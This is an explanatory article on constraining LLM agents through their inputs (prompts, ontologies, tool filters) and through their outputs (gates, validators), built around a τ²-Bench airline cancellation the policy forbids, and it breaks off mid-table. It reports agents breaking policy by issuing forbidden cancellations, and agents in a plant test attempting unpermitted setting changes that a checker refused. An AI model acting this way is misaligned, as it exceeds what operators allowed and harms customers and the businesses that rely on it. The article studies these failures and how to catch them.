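# Checking what a language model is given and checking what it produces: input and output constraints on LLM agents

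## Two places to put a rule: what the model receives and what it produces

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. An LLM agent is a language model connected to software that acts on what the model writes, for example by looking up an order, paying a refund or canceling a flight. Companies use these agents in customer service and elsewhere, and the agents have to follow domain rules, which are the rules of the field they work in, such as refund conditions, insurance terms and eligibility tests.

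An organisation can apply a domain rule at two points. An input constraint controls what the model receives, most simply through a rule written into its instructions. An output constraint checks what the model has produced, and rejects or changes anything that breaks the rule before it reaches a customer or a database. The choice matters because a model can be given the right rule and the right facts and still produce something the rule forbids.

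### How an agent runs

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each one with its number in the model's vocabulary. From that sequence the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. Let c stand for the context, meaning everything the model receives before it starts to generate, and y₁ … yₙ for the tokens of its output. Then

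p(y₁ … yₙ | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The context contains instructions, rules, retrieved documents, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. A rule in the prompt is part of this context, and it affects the output only by making some continuations more probable and others less.

The output is either text for a reader or a tool call, which is a structured request that other software carries out. To cancel a booking, for example, the model only writes the name of a function and the booking number, and the program around the model runs the function.

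*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. When the user replies, the next prompt includes the whole history, including earlier messages and tool calls.

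Each output therefore becomes part of the context for the next step. If the model tells a customer that a refund is on its way, that sentence stays in the context for everything it generates afterwards. Likewise, when a checking program blocks a tool call and returns a reason, the reason enters the context and the model can generate something else.

Codex also applies one rule in both places. Every item in its prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the content should have. One developer message serves as an input constraint by describing the sandbox, a set of limits on the files and network connections that a command may touch. The sandbox itself is an output constraint, since it confines the commands that the model issues through Codex's own shell tool. Tools from outside suppliers run without that sandbox,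 and Bolin leaves those tools to enforce their own limits.

### A cancellation the policy forbids

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents in airline, retail and telecom versions. In each task, a second language model plays the customer, while the agent follows a written policy in its prompt and uses tools to read and change a mock database. The airline version has 50 tasks and 2,000 reservations. Scoring is based on the result, chiefly whether the database ends in the right state and whether the agent passed on the required information.

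The airline's cancellation rule supplies the running example here, in a simplified form for basic economy, one of the airline's three cabin classes. The agent may cancel such a booking only if the customer has flown no segment of it and at least one further condition holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. As a formula:

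may cancel = no segment flown AND (booked within 24 hours OR airline cancelled the flight OR insurance covers the reason)

The full policy also lets business-class customers cancel, an exception that cannot apply to a basic economy ticket.

The policy sets the current time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. Suppose a customer booked a basic economy ticket 30 hours earlier, at 9 a.m. on 14 May, and declined insurance. The flight is still running, the customer has not flown any part of it, and they want to cancel because their plans changed. The first condition holds, but all three alternatives after it fail, so the agent must refuse to cancel the ticket.

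The context contains everything the model needs to refuse the cancellation. The policy is in the prompt, and the agent's call to the lookup tool adds the booking time, cabin class and insurance status. The model still generates a call to the cancellation tool, the software runs it, and the booking is cancelled. No later step catches the error, because the airline's API (the interface through which the software carries out the call) does not check the conditions. The policy includes a warning about this: "the agent must make sure the rules apply before calling the API".

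Input constraints act on this case before the model generates the call. The operator can put the rule in the prompt, repeat it next to the booking record, or have a program compute the booking's age so that the model does not have to subtract timestamps. The operator can also leave the cancellation tool off the list for this booking, but removing it during a conversation makes the provider repeat computation. Bolin explains that the provider can reuse earlier computation only where the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did, and a changed tool list breaks the match.

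Output constraints act after the model has generated the call and before the software runs it. A program called a gate inspects the call, looks up the booking, evaluates the formula and rejects the cancellation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes an executable version of this airline rule, which denies any call to cancel a booking that meets none of the permitted grounds.

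The agent's message to the customer needs its own check. If the agent wrongly writes that a ticket is refundable and calls no tool, a gate on tool calls won't catch the error. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) evaluates what an agent did separately from what it told the customer about the policy.

Agents do fail in this way. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, August 2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT 5.4, without any guard, on the 24 airline tasks where the agent has to refuse a forbidden change. The model succeeded in 86.5% of attempts, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 75% of the tasks. An agent built on a smaller model, with 26 billion parameters, did far worse. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that 66.3% of that agent's calls that changed the airline database broke a clause of the policy. The figure drops to 36.8% if the clause requiring the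 customer's confirmation is read more permissively, so many of the violations were missing confirmations rather than forbidden cancellations.

Scores on τ²-bench need to be interpreted with some care. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 47 of 100 airline conversations, 13 of them serious enough to stop the agent from completing the task. Some policy clauses are also ambiguous. The policy forbids changes to the flights in a basic economy booking but has no clause on whether the agent may achieve the same result by cancelling the booking and making a new one. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses two such tasks to argue that the benchmark can count a gap in the policy as an agent's error. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released a successor on 18 March 2026, and its announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, lists corrections to wrong expected actions and ambiguities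 in the older tasks. The 30-hour cancellation avoids such ambiguity because the booking record and the flight's status settle every condition.

The successor also has a new banking domain, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2, the best model Sierra tested, solved about 25% of the tasks, and 40% when the testers gave it exactly the documents it needed. This suggests that finding the right text is only part of the difficulty. The remaining 60% is not a violation rate, because an agent can fail a task without breaking any rule.

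### Input-side, process-side and output-side coupling

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, describe FAOS, a commercial agent platform that stores each industry's knowledge in an ontology, a machine-readable description of a field's concepts, their relations and the constraints on them. They call the connection between the ontology and the language model "neurosymbolic coupling" because it joins a neural network to explicit symbols, and they classify it by where the ontology takes effect.

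Input-side coupling controls what the model receives. FAOS writes definitions from the ontology into the prompt, up to a default limit of 2,000 tokens, and offers the agent only the tools for its field. It also withholds tools whose quality score falls below a threshold, which is higher in regulated industries. Process-side coupling works during execution. Sensitive operations wait for a person's approval, a "quality judge" scores the answer, and low-confidence cases go to a supervising agent or a human. Tuan and Sanyal propose output-side coupling, which would compare the finished output with the ontology, but FAOS does not have it yet.

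They arrange these mechanisms in six levels. The last column of the table applies each level to the airline case.

| Level | Name | What the ontology does | In the airline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Ungrounded | Nothing | The model has only its training to go on |
| L1 | Context-Injected | Supplies context for the prompt | The cancellation rule is in the prompt |
| L2 | Discovery-Constrained | Filters the available tools | The agent sees airline booking tools and no others |
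| L3 | Process-Gated | Enforces approvals and escalation | A supervisor approves cancellations |
| L4 | Output-Validated | Checks outputs after generation | A program tests the call or message against the rule |
| L5 | Closed-Loop | Does all of the above and grows with experience | Cases outside the rules lead to additions that experts review |

Tuan and Sanyal place FAOS at L2 to L3. The weakness they see there is that "an agent can receive perfect context yet emit constraint-violating output", and their name for it is asymmetric neurosymbolic coupling: the system applies the ontology rigorously to what goes in and does not apply it to what comes out. The 30-hour cancellation is a plain instance. (Their own experiment, of 1,800 runs, measured the benefit of better input and left L4 untested.)

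The process-side category overlaps with output constraints in the sense used here. An approval step that holds a cancellation for a supervisor's review acts on a tool call the model has already generated, and the quality judge reads a finished answer. Tuan and Sanyal file the judge under process, noting that it assesses quality and not compliance with the ontology. Their categories depend partly on where a check sits and partly on what it looks for. For an operator enforcing a rule, position is the more practical test, because the harm happens when the call runs. If FAOS classed cancellations as sensitive, the forbidden one would wait for human approval at L3 even without ontological output validation, though the reviewer might not notice the 30 hours.

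Tuan and Sanyal also make a broader claim, that current enterprise systems constrain the inputs of agents but not their outputs. Their evidence comes from a single platform, FAOS, which they list among the limits of their findings. The claim was already wrong about the market when their May 2026 version appeared. Nine months earlier, AWS had put a validator, a program that checks whether an output complies with the rules, on general sale. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS, 6 August 2025) describes the service, which uses formal verification to test model outputs against a customer's business rules.

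Researchers had also been working on output checks. Yu and colleagues list seven other systems that check an agent's tool calls against a policy. One of them is ToolGuard, from 2025, which its developers tested on the airline policy of τ²-bench's predecessor. General content filters are a weaker counter-example because they look for unsafe content. Llama Guard, which Yu and colleagues also cite, sorts prompts and responses by safety category, and a polite message confirming the forbidden cancellation would not fall into any of the unsafe categories.

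The fact that a product is on sale doesn't show that it is widely used, and neither AWS's announcement nor the FAOS paper reports how many companies check outputs against their own rules. The claim may therefore still describe most deployments. It certainly describes an operator who constrains only the prompt and the tool list, and the standard set-up of τ²-bench, where the policy goes into the prompt and the API cancels the booking without checking whether the policy allows it.

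## How input constraints work and how much they help

An operator can choose the text and tools a model receives, and can also decide whether the software calls the model at all. FAOS uses its ontology to choose the text and tools, and Tuan and Sanyal describe both processes in enough detail to follow step by step.

### Fitting an ontology into the prompt

The FAOS ontology has three layers. The role layer describes how people in a job make decisions, which figures they watch, how they write and what they may approve. The domain layer holds the industry's concepts, its metrics and their healthy ranges, and the regulations that apply. The interaction layer records how work passes between roles, including approval chains and escalation paths.

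For each request, a program turns these layers into prompt text:

1. It loads the ontology for the customer's industry.
2. It merges in the customer's own changes.
3. It extracts the definition of the agent's role.
4. It selects the domain content that bears on the request.
5. It selects the handoffs and approvals that involve the role.
6. It writes all of this out as ordinary text.
7. It cuts the text to the token budget, giving priority to the role layer, then the domain layer, then the interaction layer.

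The last step can remove a rule. Suppose the role text takes 400 tokens, the domain text 1,500 and the interaction text 300, and the budget is the default 2,000. The program cuts 200 tokens from the interaction layer. If those tokens include the line requiring a supervisor's approval for cancellations, the model generates its answer without that rule. With a smaller budget, the program could also cut some regulations before it cuts the notes on how the role writes.

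*Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing* (Tuan, 2026) describes a newer program that partly fixes this. It gives regulations their own section and keeps that section and the role section even when they exceed the target of 800 tokens. It still cuts interaction content first, so approval rules remain the most likely to be lost.

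### Filtering the tool list

FAOS also scores each registered tool against the request:

score = w₁ × text match + w₂ × domain match + w₃ × capability match + w₄ × role match

The domain match depends on labels from the ontology's hierarchy. It is 1 if the tool's label is the same as the agent's, 0.5 if the tool's label is a broader category that contains the agent's, and 0 otherwise. Take an airline agent with the label travel.airline.bookings that needs to cancel a booking. With invented weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and invented match values, three tools might score as follows:

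| Tool | Label | Text | Domain | Capability | Role | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel flight booking | travel.airline.bookings | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Cancel any airline order | travel.airline | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Cancel hotel booking | travel.hotels | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |

The hotel tool ranks last despite having the best text match. It still scores 0.51 because the formula adds its terms, so it drops off the list only if the system also applies a cut-off. The top-ranked tool would carry out the forbidden 30-hour cancellation. No term in the formula depends on the booking's age, so this filter treats permitted and forbidden cancellations alike.

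FAOS applies its quality thresholds before scoring, and a tool that belongs to several domains must meet the highest of their thresholds. If the threshold were 0.9 for healthcare and 0.7 for retail, a tool labelled for both and rated 0.8 would be unavailable in either. Tuan and Sanyal call this rule "a formal safety guarantee", but it only guarantees that every available tool meets the strictest threshold that applies to it. It doesn't prevent the agent from misusing a highly rated tool, for example by cancelling the wrong booking.

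Tuan and Sanyal tested the injected text but not the tool filter. Babu and Iyer (2026) tested filtering in *ToolMenuBench*, where they ran seven models on office tasks, such as updating a calendar event, with 25, 100 or 250 tools in the registry. The models completed 32.1% of the tasks when they saw every tool, and 22.1% when they saw only the five tools whose descriptions shared the most words with the task. With a "state-aware" filter, which shows a tool only when its preconditions hold, they completed 24.0%. When the filter also required a tool's effects to move the task toward its goal at that step, they completed 85.7%.

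That last result needs some discounting. The winning filter left 0.99 tools visible on average, so it had mostly determined the choice before the model ran. This was possible because Babu and Iyer had specified the preconditions and effects of every tool in a synthetic registry, and few companies will have such descriptions ready. Results under this filter also varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.8 completing all its tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 62.2%.

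Of all the input constraints, the state-aware filter comes closest to enforcing rules, though its success rate does not reflect this. It cut premature calls, the ones a model makes before a tool's preconditions hold, from an already low 0.04 per task to zero. If an airline wrote its cancellation conditions into the cancellation tool's preconditions, the model would never see that tool for the 30-hour booking. But the operator has to evaluate the same formula that a gate on the tool call would use, and the software has to refuse calls to tools that are off the list. Babu and Iyer say that filtering does not replace authorization checks.

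A short list can also leave out the tool the agent needs. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed list of five tools contained the right one for only 64.7% of queries on ToolBench, a benchmark with 3,251 tools. They then trained a small program to vary the length of the list with the query. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from these lists, compared with 87.1% from lists of five. Anthropic reported a similar benefit in November 2025 from letting the model search for tools when it needs them. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. These figures all measure how often the model picked the right tool or finished the task, so none of them is a violation rate.

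### Refusing to call the model when facts are missing

A sufficiency gate keeps the software from calling the model until the necessary facts are there. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built one into HAIMEDA, a system that helps a German expert witness write damage reports on medical devices and that also checks the finished text. Before the model drafts the account of the damage, the gate evaluates this formula:

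ready = (device type AND serial number AND category) OR (category AND damage description AND party involved)

Each name stands for a condition that a program can test, usually that the input contains the item. The first branch checks for a full technical identification of the device, and the second checks for enough narrative to satisfy legal requirements. The gate blocks the draft only when both branches fail, so an input without a serial number can still pass through the second. A missing category always blocks the draft because both branches require one.

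Other rules apply only in certain cases. If the input contains a safety-critical term, the expert must also supply a failure mode and a regulatory risk class:

safe to proceed = NOT critical term OR (failure mode AND risk class)

Smaller gaps produce a warning and let the draft go ahead.

In 100 test runs, the gate caught every missing required condition and took less than 20 milliseconds on average. This result covers only the conditions the designers had encoded, for one kind of report and one expert, and Sigloch and Benzmüller did not measure how much the gate alone improved the reports. A gate of this kind mostly tests whether a fact is present, so a wrong serial number still satisfies the condition. The safety rule depends on a keyword, so a description of the danger in other words would presumably not trigger it.

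Putting this check outside the model makes sense because models often answer questions without the information they need. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information. Sometimes their reasoning identified the missing information, but they gave a definite answer anyway. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a similar test, which removed the correct answer from clinical multiple-choice questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option. Most models still picked a wrong answer.

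An airline could require the booking time, cabin class, flown segments, flight status and insurance details before the model deals with a cancellation. This would stop the model from deciding before it has looked up the booking, but it would not prevent the 30-hour cancellation. All of those facts are on record, so the gate would let the case through, and the model would still have to apply the rule correctly.

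### Formal policies used as prompt text

An operator can go further and write the rules in formal logic. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) did this in *VERAFI* for a system that answers questions about company filings, then put the result in the prompt. They used AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, described earlier, to translate accounting and securities rules into SMT-LIB, a language for logic solvers. Each of the more than 80 rules has a formal version and an English one. One rule defines the current ratio as current assets divided by current liabilities.

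A solver could test an answer against that definition. Given current assets of $12 million, current liabilities of $8 million and a stated ratio of 1.4, it would find a contradiction, since the actual ratio is 1.5. VERAFI doesn't run this kind of test. It puts the rules in Claude Sonnet 4's prompt as "soft constraints" and tells the model to verify calculations against them internally and leave the details out of the answer. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the model applied the rules.

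Akinfaderin and Subramanian give two reasons for this design. The rules can guide the model while it is still reasoning, and the system is more efficient because it does not need a separate validation layer. They say that both the English and logical versions of each rule go into the prompt. However, the algorithm they print adds only the English version, and only for the first rules on the list, up to a limit that keeps the prompt short. As printed, then, the system does not use the logical version when it answers a question.

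A plain retrieval system scored 52.4% on factual correctness. Adding an agent with a calculator, a Python environment and web search raised the score to 90.4%, and adding the rules raised it to 94.7%. Most of the improvement came from the tools, some of which do exact arithmetic outside the model. The last 4.3 points are weak evidence for the rules. The retrieval hit rates in the same paper are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test had about 21 questions, each worth about 4.8 points. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the answers.

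### The 1,800-run experiment

Tuan and Sanyal put the value of injected knowledge to a larger test. They wrote 50 tasks, ten for each of five industries: financial technology, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance. The tasks covered terminology, metrics, regulation and the perspective of a particular role. Each task ran three times under each of four conditions:

- **Ungrounded:** the model received a system prompt with no domain knowledge.
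- **Retrieved text:** the prompt also contained eight paragraphs on the industry, about 2,000 tokens in all.
- **Ontology:** the prompt contained the three layers in structured form, 2,800 to 3,200 tokens.
- **Ontology plus judge:** the prompt was the same as in the ontology condition, and a "quality judge" then scored the answer and flagged weak ones.

That makes 600 runs per model, and they repeated the whole set with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B. A separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4 graded every answer from 0 to 1. These are the mean scores for Claude Sonnet 4 as the tested model:

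| Industry | Ungrounded | Retrieved text | Ontology | Ontology plus judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | .66 | .94 | .77 | .85 |
| Insurance | .71 | .78 | .79 | .77 |
| Healthcare | .63 | .92 | .81 | .84 |
| Vietnamese banking | .47 | .77 | .76 | .81 |
| Vietnamese insurance | .45 | .72 | .74 | .75 |
| Mean | .58 | .83 | .77 | .80 |

Adding domain knowledge to the prompt, in the form of the ontology, significantly improved all three models on two of the four measures, metric accuracy (the share of cited figures that fall within the ontology's ranges) and consistency with the assigned role. Correct use of terminology did not improve significantly on any model, and citation of the right regulations improved significantly only on Qwen. The gains were largest for the Vietnamese industries, at .29 and .28, against an average of .12 for the other three. Tuan and Sanyal attribute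 this difference to the training data, which they say contained little Vietnamese regulation, so the prompt added more new information.

The ontology's structure added little over plain paragraphs. The retrieved paragraphs had the higher mean, and on Claude Sonnet 4 the difference was not significant for any measure. The comparison somewhat favors retrieval, because Tuan and Sanyal cut the paragraphs by hand from the ontology's source documents, whereas a working system has to search messier files. They also argue that a program can check answers against an ontology, but this advantage applies to output constraints.

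With the correct ranges in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's metric accuracy rose from .37 to .74. The remaining shortfall of about a quarter includes any grading errors as well as wrong figures, so it is not a violation rate. On one insurance task, about how long underwriting should take, the score rose from .07 to .69. The test strongly favored the model, because the expected answers came from the same source documents as the ontology.

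Scores fell on some tasks when the ontology was in the prompt. A question on the compliance levels of PCI-DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, went from a perfect 1.00 to .42. Two insurance questions on terminology went from .81 to .50 and from .87 to .57. Tuan and Sanyal suggest that the injected text displaced what the model already knew. But the retrieved paragraphs also added text to the prompt, and the same three tasks scored 1.00, .93 and 1.00 with them. If the drops are real, the ontology's structured format is a more likely cause than the mere addition of text.

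The PCI-DSS drop may be mostly noise, because each score is an average of only three answers, and the model scored .89 on the same question when it had the same ontology in its prompt and a judge was added. The two insurance drops look more reliable, because the model's scores were low and nearly the same in both conditions with the ontology.

The added judge made no significant difference to any measure because it did not change the answers. The gap between .77 and .80 therefore comes from variation between runs and gives a rough idea of its size. In financial technology the two conditions differ by .08, as much as the ontology's whole gain in insurance. Tuan and Sanyal designed the judge only to flag weak answers, to keep the comparison fair. In a live system, a flagged answer would go to a supervising agent or a person, but the experiment did not measure what they would do with it.

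The 1,800 runs also cover far fewer separate cases, because they repeat the same tasks. Three of the measures used 15 tasks each, and terminology used 20. Claude Sonnet 4 was both the grader and one of the tested models, so it graded its own answers, and Tuan and Sanyal have not compared its grades with those of human experts. They cite research in other fields where experts and model graders agreed only 64% to 68% of the time. They estimate that a 35% disagreement rate would shrink the gain in metric accuracy from .37 to about .24, which is still a large effect. Tuan also has a commercial interest, as he discloses in the later paper that he co-founded the company behind FAOS.

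Scoring answers by vocabulary can mislead, because a model can use the right term and still apply the wrong rule. In that later paper, OpenAI's GPT-5 and a locally trained version of Qwen3.6-27B each used at least one expected term in 36 of 40 answers on Vietnamese finance. But when Tuan scored the questions as if they were answers, 26 of the 40 passed.

Studies of coding agents have also produced mixed results. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites one study in which files of project instructions cut running time by 28% and another in which such files lowered the success rate and raised costs by more than 20%.

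### A newer test on a working plant

The models in the 1,800-run experiment are now old, but Joo and Kim found gains of a similar size in *Narrow and Deep* (October 2026). They tested four open-weight models on nine situations replayed from the records of a Korean air-handling plant, and registered their main hypotheses in advance. For each task they had identified the most tempting wrong conclusion, such as blaming a fault for a stop that the plant's own automatic control had caused. The models avoided that mistake in 60.5% of trials when given only the names and units of the measuring points, and in 80.2% when the prompt contained a text generated from the plant's ontology. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 3 to 38 percentage points.

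Almost all of the gain came from three tasks whose answers appear in the text, where the rate of avoiding the mistake rose by 45 to 70 points. In four others, the models already avoided the mistake without help. The text lacked the relevant lesson for the remaining two, and the rate rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. For operators, this means a general description of the field is unlikely to replace the specific rule a case depends on.

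An operator who leaves a rule in a searchable manual is relying on the model to look it up. When Joo and Kim put the plant's documents behind a search tool instead of placing the ontology text in the prompt, the overall task score fell from .777 to .597, even though the documents contained more information. The models used the search tool in only 21 of 108 trials. When the models could query the ontology directly, the largest, GLM-5.2, did about as well as it had with the text in its prompt, because it made queries in every trial. EXAONE-4.5-33B did so in only 2 of 27.

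Joo and Kim also let agents control the live plant, with a separate program checking every command. Each agent had a goal and access to the plant's ontology, but had to learn from refusals which setting it was allowed to change. Over 14 runs, the program refused 25 of 61 commands. Eleven of the refused commands were attempts to change the chilled-water temperature, which the ontology recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. This was sound engineering advice, but it probably led the agents to try a change the operator had not permitted.

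## Why a correct input does not guarantee a compliant output

Giving a model the cancellation policy and the correct booking record makes the forbidden 30-hour cancellation less likely but not impossible, because the context only changes the probabilities from which the software draws the output.

### Lowering a probability and removing it

Let y stand for a whole output, such as a tool call or a message, and p(y | c) for the probability that the model produces it in context c. Let V(y) be 1 if y complies with the domain rules and 0 if it breaks one. The violation rate in that context, ε, is the total probability of the violating outputs:

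ε = Σ p(y | c) × (1 − V(y))

Adding the rule to the prompt, or repeating it next to the booking record, changes c and therefore the distribution over outputs. If the change works, ε falls but stays above zero, because the model gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability. It computes these probabilities by giving each token a score, raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Every finite sequence of tokens therefore has some probability, including the call that cancels the booking. Many systems discard the least probable tokens before drawing one, but they don't check whether the remaining tokens comply with the rule, so a moderately probable violation remains possible.

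This argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that violations are common. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a violation would never matter to an airline, and we can only learn how large ε is in practice by measuring it.

A validator works differently. Suppose a perfect one checks each output, and the software discards any violation and has the model generate again from the same context. The probability that the first k − 1 attempts fail and attempt k produces a particular compliant y is εᵏ⁻¹ × p(y | c). Adding this up over all k gives the distribution of released outputs:

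q(y) = p(y | c) × V(y) / (1 − ε)

Violations now have probability zero, and the compliant outputs keep their proportions. With invented figures for the 30-hour booking:

| Output | Model alone | After a perfect validator |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and explains the rule | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Refuses without a reason | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Calls the cancellation tool | 0.04 | 0 |
| Promises the customer a refund | 0.01 | 0 |

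This procedure is called rejection sampling. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes it as exact but wasteful. Here it needs only about 1.05 attempts (1/0.95) on average. But in many tasks with a strict format, fewer than 1% of a model's outputs pass, so each released output takes more than 100 attempts on average. Masking forbidden tokens during generation avoids most of that waste but can distort the proportions among compliant outputs. If a model produces only violations in some context, rejection sampling never ends, so the operator needs a limit on attempts and a fallback, such as passing the case to a person.

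### Temperature zero

Companies often set a model's temperature to zero in the hope of more reliable answers. The temperature is a number that divides the model's token scores before the software turns them into probabilities. Low values concentrate the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the software takes the most probable token at every step. In principle, the same prompt then always produces the same output.

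Setting the temperature to zero makes an agent repeat one behavior for a given input, whether or not that behavior is compliant. Suppose the model starts a forbidden cancellation call with probability 0.4, a refusal beginning "Unfortunately" with probability 0.3 and a refusal beginning "I'm sorry" with probability 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the agent cancels the booking in 40% of runs. At zero it cancels every time, even though the two refusals together are more probable, because the software picks the most probable single token, and that token starts the call. If the call's probability were 0.2 and each refusal's 0.4, temperature zero would reduce the cancellation rate from 20% to zero.

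Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on questions about documents in their context. Some questions were about things the documents did not contain, so any specific answer was invented. At temperature zero, GLM 4.5 invented answers to fewer than 2% of these questions, and DeepSeek V3 invented answers to almost 29%. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in roughly 60% of cases, but higher temperatures reduced invention for most models. Inventing a fact differs from breaking a domain rule, but the result is evidence against treating temperature zero as a safeguard.

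A model can produce different outputs from the same input even at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different outputs. The server had grouped requests into varying batches, which slightly changed the arithmetic. All 1,000 outputs matched once the company used software that computes the same result regardless of the batch.

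### Violations over many steps

An agent that rarely breaks a rule at any one step can still be likely to break one during a long run. If each step has violation rate ε and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps comply is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so

P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 1% per step, the probability of at least one failure in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that this probability passes one half at 69 steps, but warns that the formula is only a baseline.

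Independence here means that each step has the same chance of a violation whatever happened before. An agent's steps aren't independent, because each output becomes part of the context for the next. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents doing software engineering got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the increase may come from hard tasks, which produce many errors whether or not one error causes the next.

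If the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, the software figures imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong. Independent errors at that rate would affect 91% of 50-step runs. With clustering, the share is 78%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. The total number of errors, such as forbidden cancellations at an airline, would be about the same either way.

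In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked tasks and found a larger departure from independence. Leaving out cases that no model passed, the models completed 74% of the 20-task chains, which is 33 percentage points more than multiplying their success rates on the separate tasks predicts. The successful runs made a median of 14 calls, so agents could evidently reach the goal without working through all 20 tasks one by one, which may explain some of the gap. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". An operator can use it for a first estimate, then count violations in complete runs.

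### A validator that makes mistakes

Real validators miss some violations and block some compliant outputs. Let r be the validator's recall, the share of violating outputs it catches, and f its false-block rate, the share of compliant outputs it rejects. An attempt leads to a release if the output violates a rule and the validator misses it, which has probability ε(1 − r), or if the output complies and the validator lets it through, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − f). The violating share of released outputs is therefore

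ε(1 − r) / [ε(1 − r) + (1 − ε)(1 − f)]

If ε = 5%, r = 83% and f = 2%, then 500 of 10,000 attempts break a rule, and the validator misses 85 of them. It also releases 9,310 of the 9,500 compliant attempts, so 85 of the 9,395 released outputs, or about 0.9%, break a rule. Raising recall to 95% would reduce that share to about 0.3%, while eliminating false blocks would barely change it.

The denominator, A, is the chance that an attempt ends in a release. The software always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − A it has to start again, so the mean number of attempts, m, satisfies m = 1 + (1 − A)m. This gives m = 1/A, which here is 1/0.9395, or about 1.06 attempts.

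A violation rate of 0.9% per step is still high for a long run. Over 50 independent steps, this validator reduces the chance of at least one violation from 92% to about 37%.

More retries make the system more likely to release an output, but they don't make a released output more likely to comply. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a general formula for resampling with an imperfect verifier, in which the success rate rises with the number of attempts and then levels off. It levels off at the share of accepted outputs that comply, which is 99.1% in this example.

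The calculation also assumes that every case is equally difficult, which is rarely true. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and fairly small model, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on Iyengar's sample of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

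When some inputs are much harder than others, retrying can cancel out the benefit of a validator. Suppose the 5% average arises because the model always complies on 95% of bookings and always tries a forbidden cancellation on the rest. If the validator misses 17% of those attempts at random and the software keeps retrying, a forbidden call eventually gets through on every difficult booking. Violations then make up 5% of released outputs, the same as without a validator. With a limit of three attempts, the share is about 2%, and with no retries it is about 0.9%. After a rejection, it may be safer to refuse or hand the case to a person than to generate again.

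Whether misses are random depends on the validator. A program that evaluates the cancellation formula always gives the same result for the same call, so it blocks the 30-hour cancellation on every retry. For the same reason, it never catches a violation of a rule that nobody encoded. A language model used as a judge is less predictable, but adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

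### Compliant outputs that are wrong

A perfect validator does not guarantee a correct result either, because it tests an output against rules and recorded facts, and the recorded facts can be wrong. Suppose a time-zone error makes the record show a booking time of 7 p.m. on 14 May instead of 9 a.m. The ticket then appears to be 20 hours old, which is within the 24-hour limit. In the table below, "compliant" means that the output agrees with the policy as applied to the record.

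| | Compliant output | Violating output |
|---|---|---|
| **Right context** (record shows 30 hours) | The agent refuses to cancel. This is the correct result. | The agent calls the cancellation tool. A gate can block the call. |
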